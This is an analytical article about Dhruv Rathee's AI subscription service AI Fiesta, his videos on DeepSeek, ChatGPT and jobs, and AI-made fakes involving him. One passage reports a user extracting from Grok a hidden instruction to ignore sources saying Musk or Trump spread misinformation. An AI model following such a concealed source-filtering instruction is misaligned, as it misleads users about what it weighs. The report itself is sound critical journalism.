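By the end of October 2026, AI Fiesta was selling a year's subscription for ₹7,999, or about ₹667 a month. AI Fiesta's *Access 10+ Premium AI tools like Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, in one Subscription* presents this as 33% off a list price of ₹11,999. The annual plan had cost about ₹10,000 at launch, so the real reduction was about 20%. The new price was still well above ChatGPT Go's launch price. The allowance remained 3 million tokens a month, and the company gave no refunds.

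AI Fiesta also told buyers that they would save more than ₹95,000 a year compared with five separate subscriptions. The arithmetic is correct, but only someone who would otherwise have bought all five at full price would save that much.

By November the product had grown, and AI Fiesta's *World's Best AI Models & Tools. One Subscription* advertised more than 100 models and tools for making images, videos, slides and websites. A "Consensus" mode combines the points models agree on into one answer and marks where they differ. The advertised chat allowance was "up to 36 million words" a year, but the company seems to have confused words with tokens. Twelve months at 3 million tokens comes to 36 million tokens, or about 27 million words by AI Fiesta's own conversion.

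The models on display included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable) were missing, although AI Fiesta had promised subscribers automatic upgrades: "When GPT-6 drops, you get it." The service may already offer these models, but a customer who wants the newest ones may wish to check before paying for a year.

In November, AI Fiesta claimed more than a million users and more than a million downloads. The matching figures suggest that it counts anyone who has installed the app as a user, and it gave no figure for paying subscribers alongside them. It also listed "the world's leading companies" among its customers, including the computer maker HP and TagMango, Rathee's co-founders' other business.

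## What has he said about AI, and how has he used it?

Rathee was making videos about AI two years before he sold AI subscriptions. On 16 July 2023 he published *The Truth about Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT*, which had 12.7 million views by June 2025. In the description he called AI a practical tool, then asked whether it would surpass human abilities, take people's jobs or threaten humanity's existence. He also offered the first 1,000 buyers 41% off his ChatGPT course.

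That December he made a video about Q*, an OpenAI research project, calling it "The AI which threatens Humanity" in the title. In the video's description, as copied by the social media tracking service LunarCrush, Rathee says Q* triggered the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some news reports also linked the two at the time. But a law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had not removed Altman over product safety or the pace of development.

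By his own numbering, Rathee published 55 videos from around the end of January to 14 December 2025, and at least four were about AI. The first of the 55, number 692, was about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the last, number 746, was *The DARK Side of ChatGPT*. The other two AI videos covered Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and AI in film-making. AI also draws fewer people than politics does. LunarCrush counts 5 million "engagements", apparently views, likes and comments together, for the December video and 41.9 million for his April 2024 video on Arvind Kejriwal's arrest, though that one had been online much longer.

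Rathee's views on AI extinction risk and regulation remain unclear. A title about threatening humanity doesn't establish his position on extinction risk, and neither of the 2023 descriptions clarifies it. He did not raise extinction or regulation in his published interview with Outlook Business in August 2025.

### How he explained DeepSeek

For many videos, Rathee publishes a list that pairs statements from the script with their sources. *Video #692 Resources*, his list for the DeepSeek video, has 49 entries, enough to follow the video's argument. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a chatbot on 20 January 2025 and reported that it beat OpenAI's o1 model on several mathematics and reasoning tests. Within about a week, it was the most downloaded app on Apple's store in the US and India, and the chip maker Nvidia had lost $589 billion in market value in a single day. Rathee then explained how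 DeepSeek's engineers had managed with about 2,000 chips when the biggest AI companies were using 16,000.

He or his team also tested DeepSeek's chatbot by asking it about the Uyghurs, Taiwan's status, Tiananmen Square in 1989, criticism of Xi Jinping, and Chinese censorship. Rathee contrasted its responses on these topics with its detailed answers about criticism of Modi and Joe Biden. He added that because DeepSeek had released its technology openly, others would soon make copies without the censorship. The American company Perplexity did so within weeks.

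Rathee also criticised OpenAI in the video. The company had accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, and Rathee pointed out that The New York Times, Canadian news organisations and Indian publishers had sued OpenAI itself over copyright. He concluded that the field had become competitive, because DeepSeek had shown that OpenAI was not the only company able to build such systems.

The technical explanation is the weakest part. Three of the entries are based on X posts by one user, Morgan Brown. Rathee took from him the claim that traditional AI writes every number to 32 decimal places, while DeepSeek used only eight and so needed 75% less memory. The 32 and eight are actually counts of bits, the ones and zeros in which a computer stores a number, and eight bits can distinguish only 256 values. Most of DeepSeek's rivals were already using 16 bits for much of their training, so the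 saving compared with them would be about half. Viewers would still have got the right general idea, that DeepSeek saved memory by storing numbers less precisely.

As of November 2025, Rathee had not listed this mistake on his corrections page. The page covers videos released since January 2024 and then had six entries, including a misplaced decimal point and two stray black frames. None concerned the roughly 70 videos he had released after number 671. He deserves credit for publishing corrections, but 70 videos in a row without one probably means that his team was not looking very hard.

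### Is ChatGPT making people lazy?

In *The DARK Side of ChatGPT*, Rathee asked whether AI is making people mentally lazy or only changing how they think. His main evidence, according to *Video #746 Resources*, was a 2025 MIT Media Lab experiment in which scalp sensors recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group could use ChatGPT, another could use Google search, and the third wrote unaided. The ChatGPT group showed significantly less brain activity, and Rathee told viewers that the brain "literally" switches off.

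The experiment does not show that. The signal was weaker but still present, and people can be expected to work less hard at a task when they get help with it. Researchers would need to follow more people for longer to find out whether the habit does lasting harm.

He also cited a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically, and a study of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. The survey relies on people's accounts of their own thinking. The study found a correlation, which could also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more often. This evidence makes the worry reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI made anyone's thinking worse.

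Rathee gave viewers some reasons for doubt. He recalled that Socrates had feared writing would produce only an illusion of wisdom, and that teachers in the 1970s had worried about calculators. He also discussed London taxi drivers, whose brains change as they memorise some 25,000 streets. He seems to have recommended effort, on the grounds that the brain gets stronger when people struggle with a problem, and he cited research in which brain games improved attention and processing speed. Better scores on such games are weak evidence of better thinking elsewhere, but the advice to attempt a problem before asking a chatbot does not depend on that research.

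### Jobs and India's place in AI

Rathee told Outlook Business that AI is "not here to replace us" and that "if you want a job, you'll need to know AI". He compared it to computers, which changed the whole job market and became something every applicant had to know.

The comparison supports only half of that claim. Computers did become a requirement for office work, but they also did away with typing pools. Knowing AI may help one applicant beat another for a job without creating more jobs.

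Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "godfather of AI", is much gloomier. *'Godfather of AI' says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) reported that he was still predicting mass unemployment in August 2026. This is also a forecast, though Fortune (2025) cited as evidence fewer entry-level opportunities and a fall of roughly 30% in job openings since ChatGPT's release. But American openings had been near a record high in 2022, and interest rates were rising, so AI cannot explain the whole fall. The figures are also weak evidence about India. Still, if AI does cut entry-level hiring first, the students who buy Rathee's courses are among the people with the most to lose.

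He had given viewers a darker picture of AI a few months earlier. *Video #712 Resources*, his list for the film-making video, includes reports on the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike and on digital copies replacing film extras. The first entry has Musk telling the actor Keanu Reeves that machines will one day tell stories better than people do, but Rathee's source was a newspaper report exposing the exchange as a deepfake, a video made or altered with AI to show real people saying things they did not say.

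Rathee was optimistic about India, saying it was not slow in AI and should build for its own people instead of worrying about the US and China. He argued that Chinese companies do not think about what Americans are doing when they build a product. His own video on DeepSeek suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek had compared itself with OpenAI's o1 and OpenAI accused it of learning from OpenAI's models.

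Building AI for local needs makes the most sense for language, and Rathee promised to offer AI Fiesta in every Indian language. He left open the harder question of whether India also needs its own models, while selling access to foreign ones. In a February 2026 video on the national budget, he listed AI among the subjects on which the government had left big questions unanswered.

### Do opposite biases cancel out?

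Rathee presented bias as a problem that AI Fiesta helps to solve. He told Outlook Business that DeepSeek favours the Chinese government and Grok favours Musk, but that people who see American, Chinese, Indian and European models together get every perspective, and "the biases naturally filter out". However, AI Fiesta launched with five services from American companies and one from China, and none from India or Europe.

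Comparing models helps when they disagree. Someone who asks about Tiananmen Square and sees one chatbot refuse while another answers learns something about the first chatbot, but only by trusting the second. Combining two slanted answers does not produce a true one. If all the models have the same slant because they were trained on much of the same text, six matching answers will wrongly look like confirmation.

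A model's bias can also change with the subject. In March 2025, Grok's answers about Indian politics spread widely on X, and Rathee collected them in *Video #701 Resources*. According to Grok's answers, the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew, played little or no part in the independence struggle, and Modi was India's most "communal" leader, meaning the one who most divides people by religion. Some users concluded that Grok had links to the Congress party's IT cell. As evidence of Grok's bias towards Musk, Rathee cited a user who got it to print an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A model with that instruction could still produce answers critical of Modi, so Grok and DeepSeek can't simply be placed at opposite ends of one scale.

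Rathee made a similar argument about factual errors. In his example, ChatGPT finds five mistakes in a script, Grok three and Gemini two. He said that some would be the same and some unique, which means the three together find six to nine different mistakes, more than the five ChatGPT finds alone.

It does not show how many mistakes are left. Suppose Grok found three mistakes, and only one was among the five that ChatGPT found. If Grok catches a fifth of all mistakes, as it did of ChatGPT's five, the script contains about 15, of which the two models together have found seven. If all three of Grok's finds were among ChatGPT's five, the estimated total would be only five. So extra models look most useful when many mistakes probably remain, and models that tend to overlook the same mistakes would miss even more. Some of the reported mistakes may also be false alarms, which someone has to check.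 Rathee told Outlook Business that scripts need human fact-checkers as well.

### Chatbots in the research

In the source list for *The DARK Side of ChatGPT*, Rathee's video about the dangers of relying on ChatGPT, a link to a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* ends with a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it gives. Someone on his team apparently used ChatGPT to research the video, which is a sensible way to find a paper if someone then reads it. In the DeepSeek list, he cites a Perplexity page to explain what a model's parameters are. This is a weaker practice, because such pages are AI-written summaries of other sources.

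The Grok list has a more worrying example. Somebody gave Perplexity the transcript of a Lex Fridman podcast, presumably his interview with Modi that month, with a request beginning "find 5 biggest lies in this". A chatbot given this request will tend to produce five, whether the transcript contains none or twenty. A fairer request would have asked it to check each factual claim and give a source. Rathee may have verified the results before using them, but the wording fits the complaint that he starts with his conclusion.

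### The Sikh history video

In May 2025 Rathee published an animated video about Guru Gobind Singh, the last of Sikhism's ten human Gurus, and the Sikh commander Banda Singh Bahadur. Its images were AI-generated. Press reports gathered in the OECD's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* describe quick protests from the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh authority; the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which manages major Sikh temples; and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a Sikh-led party. All three considered it disrespectful to show the Gurus in human form.

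The SGPC also accused Rathee of distorting history and threatened legal action. Delhi minister Manjinder Singh Sirsa criticised the video, and the committee that runs the city's Sikh temples filed a complaint. Rathee had taken the video down by 19 May, the day most of these objections made the national news. Mashable India quoted his explanation in its headline, "Don't Want Controversy." In those words, he conceded neither the complaint about the images nor the one about the history.

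AI was only part of the problem. Many Sikh homes have painted portraits of the Gurus, but Sikh bodies have long opposed portraying the Gurus with actors or animation, so a hand-drawn cartoon would probably have met the same objection. AI made the animation cheaper, and it may have meant that no human animator was there to warn him.

Rathee could have answered the charge of distortion with sources, as he tried to do over the Hindu epics a year later. Instead he removed the video, which ended the dispute but left the charge unresolved. The OECD's automated monitor, which classifies news reports about AI, labelled some reports of the affair an "AI incident", meaning that harm had occurred, and others only "complementary information". The inconsistency reflects a disagreement about whether religious offence counts as harm in itself.

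### Fake Rathees and an altered protester

By April 2026, others were using AI to make fake videos of Rathee. Adhikari (2026), in *How pro-BJP accounts are using AI videos of Dhruv Rathee*, examined clips in which he appears to praise Modi's government over cooking gas supplies and the railways. One Instagram account run by a self-described Modi fan had posted seven. The clips copied the look of his explainer videos, showing newspaper headlines on screen as evidence.

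Adhikari found no original footage that the clips could have been made from, and noticed robotic hands, overly bright teeth and mispronounced words. A detection tool gave every clip a score above 90% for AI. He also asked Google's Gemini, but chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI-made video. The other evidence that the clips are fake is strong. The evidence for the coordinated campaign he suggests is weaker. The clips appear to come from the same AI model, but fan accounts also copy each other's posts, and he found nothing showing that the BJP commissioned the clips.

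In October 2026, Rathee accused the YouTubers Abhi and Niyu of spreading fake news about protesters in the UK, Ameesha S (2026) reports in *Dhruv Rathee Hits Back At Youtuber Duo Abhi And Niyu*. One circulating image showed an Indian-origin man holding a Pakistani flag, which in Indian politics marks him as disloyal. Someone had allegedly used AI to add the flag. Comparing the image with the original photograph would largely settle the matter, but Ameesha S reports no such check and no reply from Abhi and Niyu.

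Rathee went further and asked, without offering evidence, whether they took orders directly from the BJP "to defame Indian citizens like this". His opponents make much the same insinuation about him, and he had rejected it days before, saying he was on nobody's payroll. Even if the image is fake, people may share it because they believe it is real.

### Does selling AI affect what he tells viewers?

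Rathee was already advertising his ChatGPT course under the July 2023 video, so it is hard to compare his later opinions with any from before he had something to sell. He has since advertised AI products under many videos on other subjects. LunarCrush has copied the descriptions of 18 videos from September 2025 to mid-February 2026, and 14 of them promote AI Fiesta or one of his AI courses. Only one of those 14 videos is about AI. Another is about the humanitarian crisis in Sudan, and its description begins with a Black Friday sale on AI Fiesta. These are popular videos and may not represent everything he published, but anyone who follows him for politics will have seen the products advertised often.

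Rathee's advice about AI and work also helps him sell his products. When he told Outlook Business that everyone would need to know AI, he was selling lessons and subscriptions. ThePrint reports that he promoted his August 2026 workshop by promising the AI tools "most important" for people's careers. He may well believe his advice, and it may be true, but he has a financial reason to repeat it and little reason to add that free tools and lessons would be enough for many people.

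There is good evidence on the other side. Rathee made *The DARK Side of ChatGPT* four months after launching AI Fiesta, when he could have left the subject alone. He called DeepSeek and Grok biased while selling access to both. His Dhruv Rathee Academy course on ChatGPT included a lesson on how "foolish students" use it, as well as the chapter on its dangers.

He tells his viewers about AI's faults, but his commercial interest is easier to see in the remedies he recommends. If chatbots are biased or wrong, he recommends comparing several, which is the service AI Fiesta sells. If AI threatens jobs, he recommends learning to use it, which his academy teaches. He came closest to recommending that people use AI less, which would earn him nothing, in the December 2025 video, where he argued for mental effort. Above that video's description, he placed a link to AI Fiesta and the promise "This AI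 will make you smarter."
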